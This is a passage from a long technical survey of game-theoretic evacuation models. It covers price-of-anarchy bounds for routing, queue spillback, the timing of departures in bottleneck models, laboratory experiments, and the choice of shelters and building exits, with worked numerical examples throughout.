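Correa and colleagues proved monotonicity for chains of parallel paths, where drivers choose among separate routes to each successive meeting point. *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's paradox and Maintains Monotonicity* (Chen, Deng and Wang, September 2026) extended this result to a wider class of networks. In the simplest of these, roads may merge but never fork after the origin, so drivers choose a route only once, at the start. The class also includes such networks joined end to end. On all of these networks, completion time in equilibrium is at most 1.58 times the planner's.

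Chen and colleagues also completed Macko, Larson and Steskal's proof that these are the only networks on which Braess's paradox can never occur, whatever the capacities and transit times. On any other network, closing roads would shorten the longest journey for some capacities and transit times.

This result supports one-way-out signs even if drivers disobey instructions at the start of the trip. If officials block every fork beyond the origin, the remaining network belongs to this class. Drivers may still crowd onto the wrong road at the start, but the loss has a known bound. That bound is relative to the best plan on the remaining roads, which may be much slower than the best plan on all the roads. The theorem also assumes a single origin, and most evacuated regions have many.

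Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025) showed that the figure of 1.58 cannot be improved on chains of parallel roads. They study indivisible vehicles, in equilibria where every vehicle reaches each junction along the way and the destination as early as possible. On these chains, such equilibria take at most twice as long as the best plan. On some chains, even the best equilibrium takes close to 1.58 times as long, and the same networks give a ratio of 1.58 for continuous traffic. The worst case for indivisible vehicles therefore lies between 1.58 and 2. On one of these bad networks, an authority would gain little by steering drivers from one equilibrium to another.

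### Drivers who only want to be out in time

All these limits assume that drivers want to arrive as early as they can. Many evacuees may care about something else, such as staying on a road they know, as long as they get out before the danger arrives. Oosterwijk, Schmand and Schröder modelled travellers who take the route they like best among those that meet their deadline.

Suppose a town has a coast road and an inland road. Each takes 10 minutes to drive and can carry 10 cars a minute. Cars leave town at 20 a minute for an hour, and a fire will cut both roads at minute 70. Everybody prefers the coast road as long as it gets them out in time. A driver who leaves on it at minute *m* gets out at minute 10 + 2*m*, so everyone who leaves in the first 30 minutes takes it, which is 600 cars. Later drivers have to use the inland road, which has been empty for half an hour and can carry only 300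 cars out before the fire arrives. In total, 900 cars get out in time. A planner who used both roads from the start would have got out all 1,200.

If the drivers had only wanted to arrive early, they would have split evenly between the two roads, with no loss. Each driver who took the coast road met the deadline, so the choice was not reckless, but it used up time that was needed on the inland road.

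The ratio here is 4/3. Oosterwijk and his co-authors prove that on networks of parallel paths the ratio is at most 2 for throughput and at most 1.58 for completion time. On series-parallel networks neither ratio has an upper limit. Having a preference as well as a deadline thus makes the completion-time ratio worse on parallel paths, where it never exceeds 4/3 if drivers minimise time.

### When queues block other roads

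The limit of 1.58 also holds only if queues take up no space. With spillback, the ratio for completion time has no upper limit, even on a network with a single fork.

In this example, a town has one street out, which ends at a fork. One branch is a ramp that holds 20 waiting cars and leads to a highway. The highway takes 10 minutes to drive but crosses a bridge that can carry only 2 cars a minute. The other branch is a back road that takes 25 minutes to drive and can carry 30 cars a minute. As before, 1,200 cars leave at 30 a minute.

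As in the earlier example with a ramp, the wait is never long enough to make the back road worth taking, so everyone chooses the ramp and the line grows back along the street. Two cars a minute get away, and the last driver is safe at minute 610. A planner who sent everybody by the back road would finish at minute 65, or at minute 64 by using the bridge as well. The equilibrium takes more than nine times as long as the best plan.

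A longer ramp would prevent this. If it had room for more than 30 cars, the wait on it would reach 15 minutes shortly after minute 1. Drivers would then start using the back road, and the last would reach safety at minute 65. Drivers are equally selfish in both cases, but with the short ramp they do most of their waiting in the street, before they can choose a route. That wait is the same whichever route they take, so it does not affect their choice.

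Halving both the bridge's capacity and the room on the ramp leaves every driver's choice unchanged and delays the last arrival to minute 1,210. In a model with continuous traffic, repeated halving makes the ratio grow without limit. In the original version, the last driver's journey takes 570 minutes, so the conjecture that no journey is longer than the planner's completion time also fails when queues take up space.

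Of all the bad examples, this one is the closest to an ordinary road. It needs only a short ramp in front of a slow exit, not a street for millions of cars or a careful balance between many routes. A model without spillback would predict a ratio of 1.02 for the same town. Analysts using such a model should therefore check the length of the predicted queues before relying on the result.

### Worst cases and real places

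The limits describe the worst network and the worst number of evacuees. Equilibria computed for particular places are usually closer to the optimum. They were within 8% of it for the Hamburg and Swiss trains, and the worst one found for Harris County was about 1.3 times the optimum. But these models have fixed capacity limits instead of queues, so they cannot show what a blocked ramp would do.

The simulation of the 2023 Lahaina fire by Lu, Tan and colleagues includes traffic that backs up. They call its junction rule game-theoretic, but the rule is designed to improve total throughput, not any driver's own arrival time. The simulation therefore has no selfish equilibrium to compare with a plan, so it gives no estimate of the price of anarchy.

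Its finding that exit capacity mattered more than routing suggests a comparison in the town with two roads. Reversing a lane might double the highway's capacity to 40 cars a minute. No queue would then form, and selfish drivers would all be safe by minute 30 in the 600-car case and by minute 50 in the 1,200-car case. With perfect coordination but no extra lane, everyone is safe by minutes 35 and 55, so the lane helps more here than coordination would.

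How much capacity helps again depends on the measure. Dahlmeier and colleagues prove that the journey time drivers face in the long run, once queue lengths are constant, changes only when capacities cross certain thresholds. With 30 cars a minute leaving the town, the long-run journey takes 25 minutes whether the highway's capacity is 20 or 29 cars a minute, because some drivers must use the back road in either case. At any capacity above 30, it drops to 10 minutes.

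Widening the highway from 20 to 29 cars a minute would bring the last car of a 1,200-car surge to safety shortly after minute 51 instead of at minute 65. Judged by the long run, the widening would be a waste of money. But at 29 the queue grows by only one car a minute, so the long run does not begin until minute 435, long after the surge is over.

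## Choosing when to leave

In the examples so far, cars left town at a given rate and drivers chose only their route. Most evacuees also choose when to leave. If they only want to be safe as soon as possible, they all leave at once. If they also value time at home and everyone knows when the hazard will arrive, they put off leaving, and the queue is longest for those who get out last.

### Everyone leaves at once

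Suppose all 600 cars reach the junction of the highway and the back road at minute 0 and line up in random order. The first 300 take the highway, where they wait less than 15 minutes. The other 300 split, with 200 taking the highway and 100 the back road, so that both roads take equally long. The last highway car waits 25 minutes, the last back-road car waits 10, and both are safe at minute 35.

That is five minutes sooner than when the same cars set out over 20 minutes, and the total evacuation time, 14,250 car-minutes, also matches the plan. Because all 600 cars are in line at the start, the wait for the highway is long enough that some drivers take the back road from minute 0, as they would under the plan.

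No driver gains by leaving later. The average driver in the crowd reaches safety shortly before minute 24, while a driver who lets everyone else go first reaches it at minute 35 at the earliest.

The drivers still lose by waiting in the road instead of at home, for 6,750 car-minutes in all. If a fire reaches the junction at minute 20, 100 cars are still standing there. If a planner had held these households at home until their turn, they would be no closer to escaping, but they would not be sitting in a line of cars. The line could also block the way to the back road.

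People who dislike queuing enough will wait for the road to clear instead of leaving with the crowd. Suppose a driver loses *w* for each minute until reaching safety and a further *a* for each minute in the queue, and a single bottleneck takes *T* minutes to clear everyone. A driver who leaves with the crowd queues for *T*/2 minutes on average and loses (*w* + *a*)·*T*/2. A driver who stays at home until the road is clear loses *w*·*T*. Leaving with the crowd is therefore better whenever *a* is smaller than *w*. A family that thinks the road is more dangerous than its house has a high *a* and may sensibly stay at home for a while.

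Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal (2014), in *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue*, studied arrival times in an experiment with 144 students. Groups of three chose when to arrive at a counter that serves one person per period, and lost 50 points for every period until service and 40 for every period in the queue. When the counter served people in order of arrival, arriving immediately was the best choice whatever the others did, and 79% of the students did so. The rest came later, which shortened the queues, so the average player earned more than in equilibrium. Each student chose only once under this rule, as an evacuee would.

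### A deadline that everyone knows

A hurricane gives days of warning, and people have reasons to delay leaving, which may include boarding up windows, finishing a shift or avoiding another night in a motel. Vickrey's queuing model was originally about commuters choosing when to leave for work, so applying it to an evacuation requires a version in which nobody may arrive late.

Suppose the hazard arrives at time *D*, and *N* cars must pass one bottleneck of capacity *ν* by then. A driver's disutility is *a* for each minute in the queue plus *b* for each minute between clearing the bottleneck and *D*, with *a* > *b*. Driving time is the same for everyone, so it can be ignored.

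The bottleneck needs *N*/*ν* minutes to let everyone through, so the first car passes *N*/*ν* minutes before *D*. It meets no queue, and its driver pays *b*·*N*/*ν*. In equilibrium no driver can lower their cost by leaving at another time, so all of them pay this amount. *A Model of Rush-Hour Traffic in an Isotropic Downtown Area* refers to this requirement as the trip-timing condition. A driver who gets through *e* minutes before *D* therefore waits for a time *q* that satisfies

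*b*·*e* + *a*·*q* = *b*·*N*/*ν*, so that *q* = (*b*/*a*)·(*N*/*ν* − *e*).

People who get through the bottleneck closest to the deadline wait longest. For each minute later that a car gets through, its wait is *b*/*a* minutes longer, so cars have to leave home at *ν*·*a*/(*a* − *b*) a minute, faster than the bottleneck lets them through.

With 6,000 cars, a capacity of 50 cars a minute and *b* equal to half of *a*, the window is 120 minutes, and cars leave at 100 a minute from 120 to 60 minutes before *D*.

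| Gets through, minutes before *D* | Leaves home, minutes before *D* | Wait in minutes | Cost of being early | Cost of queuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 120*b* | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 80*b* | 40*b* |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 40*b* | 80*b* |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120*b* |

An hour before *D*, every house is empty and 3,000 cars are in the queue. Each driver pays 120*b*, or 720,000*b* in all.

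A planner could send the cars off at 50 a minute for the whole two hours. Each car would get through at the same time as in equilibrium, but without waiting. The average penalty per driver would then be 60*b*, and the total would be half its equilibrium value. The price of anarchy is therefore 2, and the same algebra gives 2 for any number of cars, any capacity and any *a* above *b*. Drivers who mind queuing less queue for longer, so the ratio stays the same.

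This ratio measures the evacuation's burden on drivers, not their survival, since everyone is safe by *D* in both cases. A crash that cut capacity by a tenth for the last hour would leave 300 cars behind under either pattern, because neither includes any slack.

Staggered departures make nobody worse off than in equilibrium. The first driver to leave still has a loss of 120*b*, and everyone else has a smaller one. In the 600-car town, by contrast, the planner had to ask 100 drivers to take a slower road. The staggered pattern is not an equilibrium either, because the driver due to leave first could leave near the end instead, reducing their loss by almost 120*b* while pushing the last car past the deadline by about a second. People who want to stay at home break a timetable by leaving too late, whereas impatient people break it by leaving too soon.

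Commuters can arrive late if they accept a penalty, and so can some evacuees, for instance when the water rises slowly. In that case neither the first nor the last driver meets a queue, so the first driver's penalty for being early equals the last driver's penalty for being late. If the penalty for a late minute is five times that for an early one, the 6,000 cars pass from 100 minutes before *D* to 20 minutes after it. The price of anarchy is again exactly 2, according to the documentation of tabenchmark's *vickrey*, software that computes this equilibrium.

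### Laboratory tests

When a few drivers choose among a few departure times, each driver in equilibrium picks a time at random, with a certain probability for each time. *Vickrey's model of traffic congestion discretized* (Otsubo and Rapoport, 2008) gives an algorithm for finding these probabilities.

In *Bottleneck Congestion and Endogenously Determined Departure Times under Bounded Rationality*, Otsubo (2024) compared predicted departure times with the choices of 120 students. Groups of ten played 40 rounds. In each round, everyone chose a departure time between 8:00 and 9:30 in five-minute steps, aiming to arrive at 9:00. The bottleneck let through one car every five minutes. Students lost 25 points for each five minutes they arrived early and 125 for each five minutes they arrived late. They also lost points for each five minutes of travel, 120 in one version and 30 in the other.

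Under the formula above, cars leave in a burst when the penalty for queuing is barely larger than the penalty for being early, and the same is true of the ten-player game. With the low queuing penalty, each player should leave at 8:20 with a probability of 76%, whereas with the high one, departures should spread over almost an hour.

The students came close to these patterns only with practice. In the cheap version, the equilibrium average departure time was about 8:24, but the students left at 8:35 on average in the first ten rounds and at 8:26 in the last ten. In the expensive version, the equilibrium average was 8:31, and the students ended up at 8:34. In the first ten rounds, the two groups left at nearly the same average time, although the equilibria are seven minutes apart. Evacuees seldom get forty rounds of practice, so the early rounds, when people left too late, may be the better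 guide to what they would do.

Individual players' choices were much less orderly than the averages. One player repeatedly chose the same time, while others always left early or always late. Otsubo found that a model of imperfect choice, in which players choose better times more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, fits the low-cost version much better than exact equilibrium does. Small mistakes also weaken the theory's predictions. According to *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* (2024), several departure patterns with different costs can persist if drivers accept a time slightly worse than the best.

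Earlier experiments, as summarised by Otsubo, gave mixed results. Studies that looked for one fixed pattern of departures did not find it. Those that compared average behaviour with the equilibrium in which players choose departure times at random found a close match, though departures were sometimes slightly late. In the experiments in *Road traffic congestion and public information*, telling players how many had left at each time in earlier rounds did not help them coordinate.

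In most of these games, players commit to a time before they see any traffic. *Incentives and Coordination in Bottleneck Models* (2018) instead lets people who haven't yet joined the queue see it in each period and decide whether to join, like spectators leaving a basketball arena. This is closer to an evacuation in which people can watch the road from their window or on a phone.

### When the hazard's arrival is uncertain

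Forecasters rarely know *D* to the minute. Suppose the hazard will arrive at a uniformly random time in the two hours after *D*, and nobody is willing to risk being caught. Everyone then treats *D* as the deadline. Cars leave and queue exactly as before, but on average each driver leaves 60 minutes earlier than necessary. The cost per driver rises from 120*b* to 180*b* in equilibrium and from 60*b* to 120*b* under the plan, so the price of anarchy falls to 1.5. Knowing the arrival time exactly would save 60*b* per driver, as much as perfect coordination would.

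Some people accept a little risk. Let *L* be the loss to a household that is caught, and *h* the chance that a hazard still on its way arrives in the next minute. Getting through a minute later saves *b* and adds an expected loss of *h*·*L*, so the queue grows while *h*·*L* is below *b* and shrinks after that. A household that would give up a week at home, about 10,000 minutes, to avoid being caught would prefer to get through when *h* reaches 1 in 10,000. But the bottleneck can't let everyone through at once, so some drivers get through later. They wait less in the queue but face more danger than they would have chosen on an empty road.

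In *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*, Carlson, Alderson and colleagues (2013) had 50 students decide whether and when to evacuate in 47 one-minute scenarios. A screen showed the current probability that a disaster would strike. Players could leave for a shelter at any moment but could not come back. They lost points if they left and the disaster missed, and lost more if they stayed and it hit. The outcome came at exactly 60 seconds in some scenarios and at any time from 30 seconds on in others.

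When players knew when the disaster would strike, they tended to wait for better information. In one such scenario, which had 40 shelter places for 50 players, they rushed for the shelter at the end and some found it full. When the time was uncertain, many left as soon as the disaster became possible. In the model fitted to the data, a player still at home then had at most a 7% chance of leaving in any given second before the 30-second mark, and at most 37% after it. When the time was known, the maximum was 13%. This supports the idea that people treat the earliest possible moment as the deadline. The experiment had no road, and players competed only for shelter places.

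### False alarms

Now suppose that the hazard arrives at *D* with probability *p* and otherwise does not come at all, and that *n* households leave. In equilibrium each of them loses *b*·*n*/*ν*, so households keep joining the evacuation until this loss equals *p*·*L*, the expected loss from staying. With *p* at 1%, *L* at 10,000*b* and a bottleneck capacity of 50 cars a minute, 5,000 of the 6,000 households leave. If earlier false alarms have halved people's estimate of *p*, only 2,500 leave.

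A planner who weighs costs the same way would also evacuate 5,000. In a staggered evacuation, each added car means starting slightly earlier. With 5,000 cars, the first leaves 100 minutes early at a cost of 100*b*, which equals the expected loss. The queue deters as many people as a well-chosen toll would, but it wastes their time. If officials assigned departure slots by lot, leaving would cost an average of 60*b* even with all 6,000 cars on the road, so the last 1,000 households would want to leave too.

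### Households that differ

Households with different costs leave in order of *b*/*a*, lowest first. The wait grows by *b*/*a* minutes for each minute closer to the deadline, so people who mind queuing much more than being early leave before those who mind it only a little more.

This order can be the wrong one. In *The Bottleneck Model*, Small lists it among the inefficiencies of the equilibrium, alongside the queuing itself. Suppose half of the 6,000 households care for a frail relative, and each minute early costs them 2 and each minute in the queue costs them 8. For the other half, the costs are 1 and 2. The ratio of the cost of being early to the cost of queuing is 1/4 for the families with frail relatives and 1/2 for the others, so the families with frail relatives leave first and spend an average of 90 minutes in a shelter before *D*. A planner would send the others first, because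 being early costs them half as much. The equilibrium costs 990,000 in total and the best plan 450,000, so the price of anarchy is 2.2. The wrong order accounts for 180,000 of the difference.

Distance from the bottleneck has less effect on the order in which households get through when they face a deadline. A household that lives 30 minutes further away leaves 30 minutes earlier and can get through at any time it likes. If everybody leaves at once, distant households end up at the back. For example, if 3,000 cars start at the bottleneck and 3,000 start 30 minutes away, the near ones are through by minute 60. The far ones arrive at minute 30, find 1,500 cars waiting and get through between minutes 60 and 120.

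On a coast, the far group is often closest to the water. A planner can let half of the near cars through in the first 30 minutes, while the far cars are still driving, then all the far cars, and then the remaining near ones. The last car still gets through at minute 120, but everybody from the far group is out by minute 90. The analysis is much harder when drivers join the road at several points and pass several bottlenecks in turn. *The corridor problem with discrete multiple bottlenecks* gives results on when an equilibrium exists and is unique in this setting.

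Lee and Kockelman's *Evacuation Efficiency Under Different Departure Time & Destination Choice Preferences* (2024) simulates when people choose to leave in a hurricane evacuation of Houston. About 12% of the region's 7.2 million people live in the risk zones, and they can leave at any time in a six-hour window. In the "panic" version, evacuees want to arrive as early as possible, and nearly all of them leave in the first two hours. Those near the exits tend to go first, and those on Galveston Island, by the sea, leave late. In the "patient" version, evacuees each aim for a chosen arrival time and avoid being late. Their departures are spread over most of the six hours, and people on the coast leave first.

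The two versions resemble the two kinds of bottleneck game, but neither computes a Nash equilibrium. Evacuees react to travel times from 6,000 simulations with random departure schedules, not to the traffic their own choices create. If nearly everyone leaves in the first two hours, traffic may be much slower than in those simulations, and some people would do better to wait. Lee and Kockelman also don't report how soon the last evacuee is safe under each departure pattern they compare.

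### Departure times on a whole network

The bottleneck model has one road, whereas *Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs* (Frascaria and Olver, 2019) studies drivers who choose both a route and a departure time on any network. Each driver incurs a penalty for travel time and for arriving earlier or later than a common target time. In the model by Islam and colleagues, players also choose routes and timetables, but fixed road limits prevent queues.

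The algorithm for the best plan takes the routes in order of driving time, as for an earliest arrival flow. The planner sets a cost limit, uses each route exactly when a driver's cost on it would be within that limit, and adjusts the limit until everybody fits.

In the town with two roads, let *b* again be half of *a*, and let everyone have to be out by *D*. The 10-minute highway trip costs 20*b*, and the 25-minute back road trip costs 50*b*. With 1,200 cars, the limit is 70*b*. Drivers can then arrive up to 50 minutes early by highway and up to 20 minutes early by the back road, so 1,000 cars take the highway and 200 take the back road. The plan that gets all 1,200 cars out as soon as possible puts 300 on the back road. With 600 cars, the lowest-cost plan leaves the back road empty, while the fastest plan puts 100 cars on it. People with enough warning can leave earlier instead of taking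 the longer road.

If drivers mind a minute of being early as much as a minute of travelling, they want to leave home as late as possible and still be safe by *D*. Frascaria and Olver show that the best plan for them is an earliest arrival flow with time and all the roads reversed. An earliest arrival flow is best for every deadline, but in the general case, where drivers may weigh earliness and travel differently, there may be no plan that keeps as many people as possible below every level of the combined penalty at once.

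Frascaria and Olver also calculate tolls, different at each moment, under which the best plan is an equilibrium. These tolls may also allow worse equilibria. Suppose a short narrow road and a long wide one lead on from a junction, and the planner wants to fill the short one. The toll on the short road has to equal the cost of the extra driving on the long one, or everybody would crowd onto the short road. But drivers then have no preference between the roads, so all of them taking the long one is also an equilibrium. As a remedy, Frascaria and Olver propose separate tolls on lanes that can be resized from moment to moment, but they consider this far from workable on real roads. Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch (2025), in *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls*, confirm that tolled equilibria can differ in what drivers pay, even when nobody chooses a departure time.

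### Staged orders and the staggered optimum

Officials can't give every car its own departure time, but they can order one zone to leave before another. In the 6,000-car example, suppose they divide the households into equal zones and give each zone its own deadline, with the last at *D*. If people respect these deadlines and otherwise choose freely, each zone has its own small rush.

| Zones | Slot for each zone | Longest wait | Total cost relative to the optimum |
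|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.00 |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.50 |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.25 |
| 12 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.08 |

With *k* zones the ratio is 1 + 1/*k*, so a few stages achieve most of the benefit of a perfect timetable. Each household in the first zone to leave has a cost of 120*b*, the same as without any orders, and households in later zones have lower costs. Residents of the first zone could still reduce their cost by waiting for a later slot, by half if there are two zones. If a storm surge reaches the coast an hour before it reaches the inland half of the town, coastal and inland residents have different deadlines, and their rushes separate without any order.

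Impatient evacuees need a different kind of order, one that tells them when they may start. If 6,000 cars all reach the bottleneck at once, the last waits 120 minutes. If officials release four equal zones 30 minutes apart, nobody waits more than 30 minutes and the last car gets through at the same time as before. But if officials release each zone only when the previous queue has cleared, and its cars take ten minutes to reach the bottleneck, the bottleneck is empty for 30 minutes in all and the last car gets through at minute 150. It is safer to release each zone somewhat early and accept a short queue.

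In this model, staggering departures can shorten waits but can't make the evacuation finish sooner, because the bottleneck works at full capacity whether 10 cars are waiting or 3,000. Lee and Kockelman cite simulations in which staggered departures also cut the overall evacuation time. This is possible when the queue would otherwise spill back and block junctions upstream, because a timetable that keeps those junctions clear lets more cars out.

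## Choosing a shelter or an exit

Evacuees who can go to more than one place have to choose a destination as well as a route and a departure time. If the destinations have unlimited room, choosing one is part of choosing a route. Shelters with limited room are different because their places stay occupied once people take them. A family that finds a shelter full has to go elsewhere, whereas a driver can wait for space on a full road.

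The harm is also distributed differently than on a road, where a family delays everyone behind it by a few seconds. A family that takes a place in a shelter that later fills delays only the family that would otherwise have had that place, but perhaps by most of an hour.

### A small shelter nearby and a large one further away

Three hundred families leave a town at the same time. A school 10 minutes away has room for 100 of them, and a stadium 30 minutes away in the other direction has room for everyone. A family that finds the school full has to drive back through the town to the stadium, which takes another 40 minutes. No queues form on the roads, and families reach the school in random order.

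If nobody knows that the school is small, all 300 families drive there. The first 100 get in, and the other 200 reach the stadium at minute 50.

Now suppose everyone knows that the school has 100 places, but no family knows how early it will arrive. If *N* families try the school, and *N* is at least 100, each gets a place with probability 100/*N*. Its expected journey in minutes is

10 · 100/*N* + 50 · (1 − 100/*N*) = 50 − 4,000/*N*.

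The direct trip to the stadium takes 30 minutes, which equals the expected time of trying the school first when *N*, the number of families who do so, is 200. If fewer families tried the school, it would be faster on average and more would switch to it. In equilibrium, 200 families therefore head for the school and half of them find it full.

An authority could instead hand out 100 tickets for the school and send everybody else straight to the stadium.

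| | Families that try the school | Families that find it full | Total evacuation time in family-minutes | Last family safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no school | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | minute 30 |
| Families find out on arrival | 300 | 200 | 11,000 | minute 50 |
| Families know it will fill | 200 | 100 | 9,000 | minute 50 |
| The authority assigns the places | 100 | 0 | 7,000 | minute 30 |

In equilibrium, the school saves no time overall. It saves 100 families 20 minutes each but delays another 100 by 20 minutes each, because people keep trying for a place until trying is no better on average than the safe choice. The price of anarchy is 1.29 for total evacuation time and 1.67 for completion time.

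Enlarging the school to up to 150 places would not help either. With 150 places, all 300 families would try it and the total would still be 9,000 minutes. Each place beyond 150 saves 40 minutes, because one more family no longer has to turn back. If the authority assigns the places, every place saves 20 minutes, starting with the first.

A count of free places in a shelter helps only if it accounts for the families already on their way. Suppose a school holds 100 families and is 10 minutes away, families leave for it at 10 a minute, and the radio announces when it is full. The hundredth family leaves at minute 10 and arrives at minute 20. If people rely on the radio, 200 families have left by then, and 100 of them find the school full. Drivers make the same mistake when they choose a road by the queue they can see. Booking a place before leaving prevents these wasted trips.

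People take fewer risks when the danger is greater. Suppose a flood will cut the roads at minute 45, so a family that finds the school full will not reach the stadium in time. If families consider being caught in the flood as bad as a 500-minute journey, about 104 of them will try the school and about four will be caught.

### Fair and efficient use of shelter places

Full shelters can also lock people into bad arrangements. Suppose two families each have a place in the shelter next to the other's house, and both shelters are full. Neither family can move alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although both would gain by swapping.

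*Evacuation Simulation with Limited Capacity Sinks* (Flötteröd and Lämmel, 2010) simulates a tsunami evacuation of Padang, a city on the west coast of Sumatra. A person who has a shelter place does best by keeping it, so a simulation in which people only revise their own choices gets stuck near its starting assignment. Flötteröd and Lämmel therefore also let people swap shelter places.

In Flötteröd and Lämmel's simulation, 224,798 people have to reach safety on foot. The danger zone contains 42 hypothetical shelter buildings with room for about 31,500 people, or 14% of the total, and everyone else has to walk out. In each round, the program moves everybody through the streets, records the walking times and lets some people revise their plans. They can take a new route or move to a shelter that still has room, and two people can swap shelters if both gain. After many rounds, hardly anyone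 can improve their own time. Flötteröd and Lämmel call this assignment fair and treat it as an approximate Nash equilibrium.

To find the efficient assignment, they keep the procedure but count each person's walking time plus the delay that person causes others. This is the same sum that Wardrop's planner makes equal across routes. Two people now swap whenever this lowers their combined total, even if one of them ends up with a longer walk.

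Flötteröd and Lämmel then ask how large the shelters need to be. A person needs a place only if they cannot walk out of the zone in time. If a shelter holds people who could have walked out, the program makes it up to 5% smaller. If everyone inside needs to be there, the program makes it 5% larger. People who need a place also get priority. The sizes have to change gradually because sending people out of a shelter adds to the crowd in the streets, which can leave others without enough time to escape.

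They ran each assignment once with fixed shelters and once with adjustable ones. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds and simulated a tenth of the population. In an earlier version of the paper, Flötteröd and Lämmel report that with fixed shelters, more than 100 simulated people failed to get out in time under the fair assignment, compared with about 20 under the efficient one. For the whole city, that would be more than 1,000 people compared with about 200. When the program could adjust the shelters, the fair assignment needed more than 400% additional capacity and cut the average evacuation time by about a minute. The efficient assignment needed less shelter capacity than the city started with.

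The efficient assignment should also have had the lower average evacuation time, but it did not. Flötteröd and Lämmel attribute this to their approximate algorithms, and note that people kept out of the shelters have a longer walk to the edge of the zone. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how much selfish choices worsen an evacuation. The difference in shelter places is more convincing because it is so large, although it comes from single runs.

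When people choose routes selfishly, they may congest the streets more, so that fewer can walk out in time and more need a shelter. If so, a city needs fewer shelter places if it uses its streets better. Flötteröd and Lämmel propose building the shelters that the efficient assignment requires and giving out tickets for them, first to people such as the elderly and pregnant women.

### When the authority chooses the shelters first

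An authority that cannot assign places can still decide which shelters to open. Two-level (bilevel) models treat this as a game in which the authority moves first and the evacuees respond with a user equilibrium. The authority judges each set of shelters by the resulting equilibrium. In the town with the school, a two-level model would predict that opening the school saves no family-minutes and delays the last family by 20 minutes. A planner who expects families to go where they are told would instead predict a saving of 2,000 family-minutes.

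Choosing which shelters to open is difficult because every possible set has its own equilibrium. There are 70 sets to compare when four of eight sites can open, and 184,756 when ten of twenty can.

The four such models that Kim and colleagues list differ in what the authority knows and decides. In Kongsomsaksakul and colleagues' 2005 model, the authority knows how many people will come and chooses the shelter locations, while the evacuees choose a shelter and a route. Kulshrestha and colleagues (2011) also let the authority decide how many shelters to open and how large each should be, and they plan for low, expected and high numbers of evacuees. Shen and colleagues (2008) measure regret, the extra time a journey takes because the authority had to decide before it knew the conditions. They take the largest regret in each scenario and choose shelters that keep its average over the worst scenarios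 low. Li and colleagues (2012) also plan for several scenarios.

Models of this kind usually assume steady traffic. They can show that two shelters draw too many cars onto the same road, but they can't show when a shelter fills or who arrives after it is full.

An authority can also assign evacuees to shelters but let them choose their own departure times and routes. This makes sense when only the authority knows how many places are left. It assigns the people who are about to leave so that their total travel time is as short as possible and no shelter overfills. The resulting traffic changes the travel times that the authority used, so a modeller has to alternate between calculating the assignment and calculating the traffic, subtracting new arrivals from each shelter's remaining places as time passes.

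Assigning shelters prevents wasted trips, but queues can still form. In the town with 600 cars, all the drivers would still crowd onto the highway if both roads led to the same shelter and everyone had a place there.

In Kim and colleagues' own model, shelters take everyone who comes, but relief supplies, at one set per person, can run out. Unlike shelter places, supplies can be topped up after the disaster, from trailers parked up to 5 kilometres away.

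In their results, assigning people to shelters centrally did not noticeably reduce the worst-case shortage of supplies when only two shelters were open, with either two or five trailers, and in some cases made it up to 11% larger. With six shelters open, central assignment cut the shortage by 59% to 91%, probably because more shelters give people who choose for themselves more ways to spread out unevenly. Moving supplies after the disaster lowered the combined penalty for shortage and evacuation time by 7% to 32% with two trailers, but by less than 6% with five, since five trailers let the planner put supplies close to most shelters in advance.

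### Choosing a way out of a building

An exit is more like a road than a shelter because it keeps letting people through. The earliest well-known exit-choice game, in *Game Theory Based Exit Selection Model for Evacuation* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2006), treats all the evacuees as one player trying to get everyone out quickly, rather than as competitors. The survey *Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (2019) describes the opponent as an imaginary player who blocks exits to make the evacuation as slow as possible. According to *Game theory model of exit selection in pedestrian evacuation*, the payoffs depend on the distance to each exit, its width and the density of the crowd.

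Suppose an opponent can block one of two exits. The wide exit takes 2 minutes when it is clear and 4 when it is blocked, and the narrow one takes 3 and 6. If the evacuees always used the wide exit, the opponent would always block it. In equilibrium, the evacuees use the wide exit with 60% probability, and the expected time is 3.6 minutes whichever exit the opponent blocks. The model then adjusts these probabilities for each person's distance to the exits, because people go past a nearer exit only if it is congested.

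The game thus predicts how a crowd should divide to protect itself against the worst possible congestion, but it does not show that each person is content with their own exit.

Ehtamo, Heliövaara and colleagues (2010), in *Game theoretic best-response dynamics for evacuees' exit selection*, make every evacuee a player who regularly compares the exits and picks the one with the shortest total walking and queuing time. The queuing time depends on how many of the people heading for an exit are closer to it, and not only on how many use it, so this is not one of Rosenthal's congestion games. Ehtamo and colleagues prove that the game still has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random, and they give an upper limit on the number of rounds needed to find it.

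If everyone walks at the same speed, *N* people settle on their exits in at most *N* rounds. The person with the shortest walk to any exit has nobody ahead of them there, so that exit is best for them whatever the others do. The next to settle is the undecided person who can get out soonest, counting only people who have already settled. No other undecided person can be ahead of them at that exit, because that person would get out sooner still. Each round therefore settles at least one more person.

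In a hall, 60 people are all about 5 seconds from exit A and 35 seconds from exit B, and those furthest from A are nearest to B. Each door lets one person through per second. In equilibrium, 45 people use A and 15 use B, and the last person at each door leaves after 49 seconds. If everyone used A, the last person would leave after 64 seconds.

How quickly people reach this equilibrium depends on when each of them reconsiders. Suppose everyone first heads for A. If people reconsider one after another, starting with the person furthest from A, a single round is enough. If they all reconsider at once, 29 people turn towards B because it is empty, and in the next round 27 of them turn back. Fewer people switch each round, and the crowd settles after 15 rounds.

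The cost is only an estimate of the time a person will need to get out. If 40 people are standing at a door that lets one through per second, someone 20 seconds away expects to need 60 seconds. But half the queue will have left by the time this person arrives, so the actual time is 40 seconds. Comparing the exits repeatedly corrects the error as people get closer, though by then some may have set off for the wrong exit.

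Later models change what people know when they choose. In *A novel game theory based exit selection model in emergency conditions*, people choose in stages and can see earlier choices, and their character also affects the decision. *An agent-based simulation model of pedestrian evacuation based on Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Wang, Ge and Comber, 2022) simulates pedestrians who are uncertain what others will do and choose their best step based on the congestion they predict. These pedestrians got out faster than those who followed others at random or took the shortest route. Average evacuation time fell as their share of the crowd rose.

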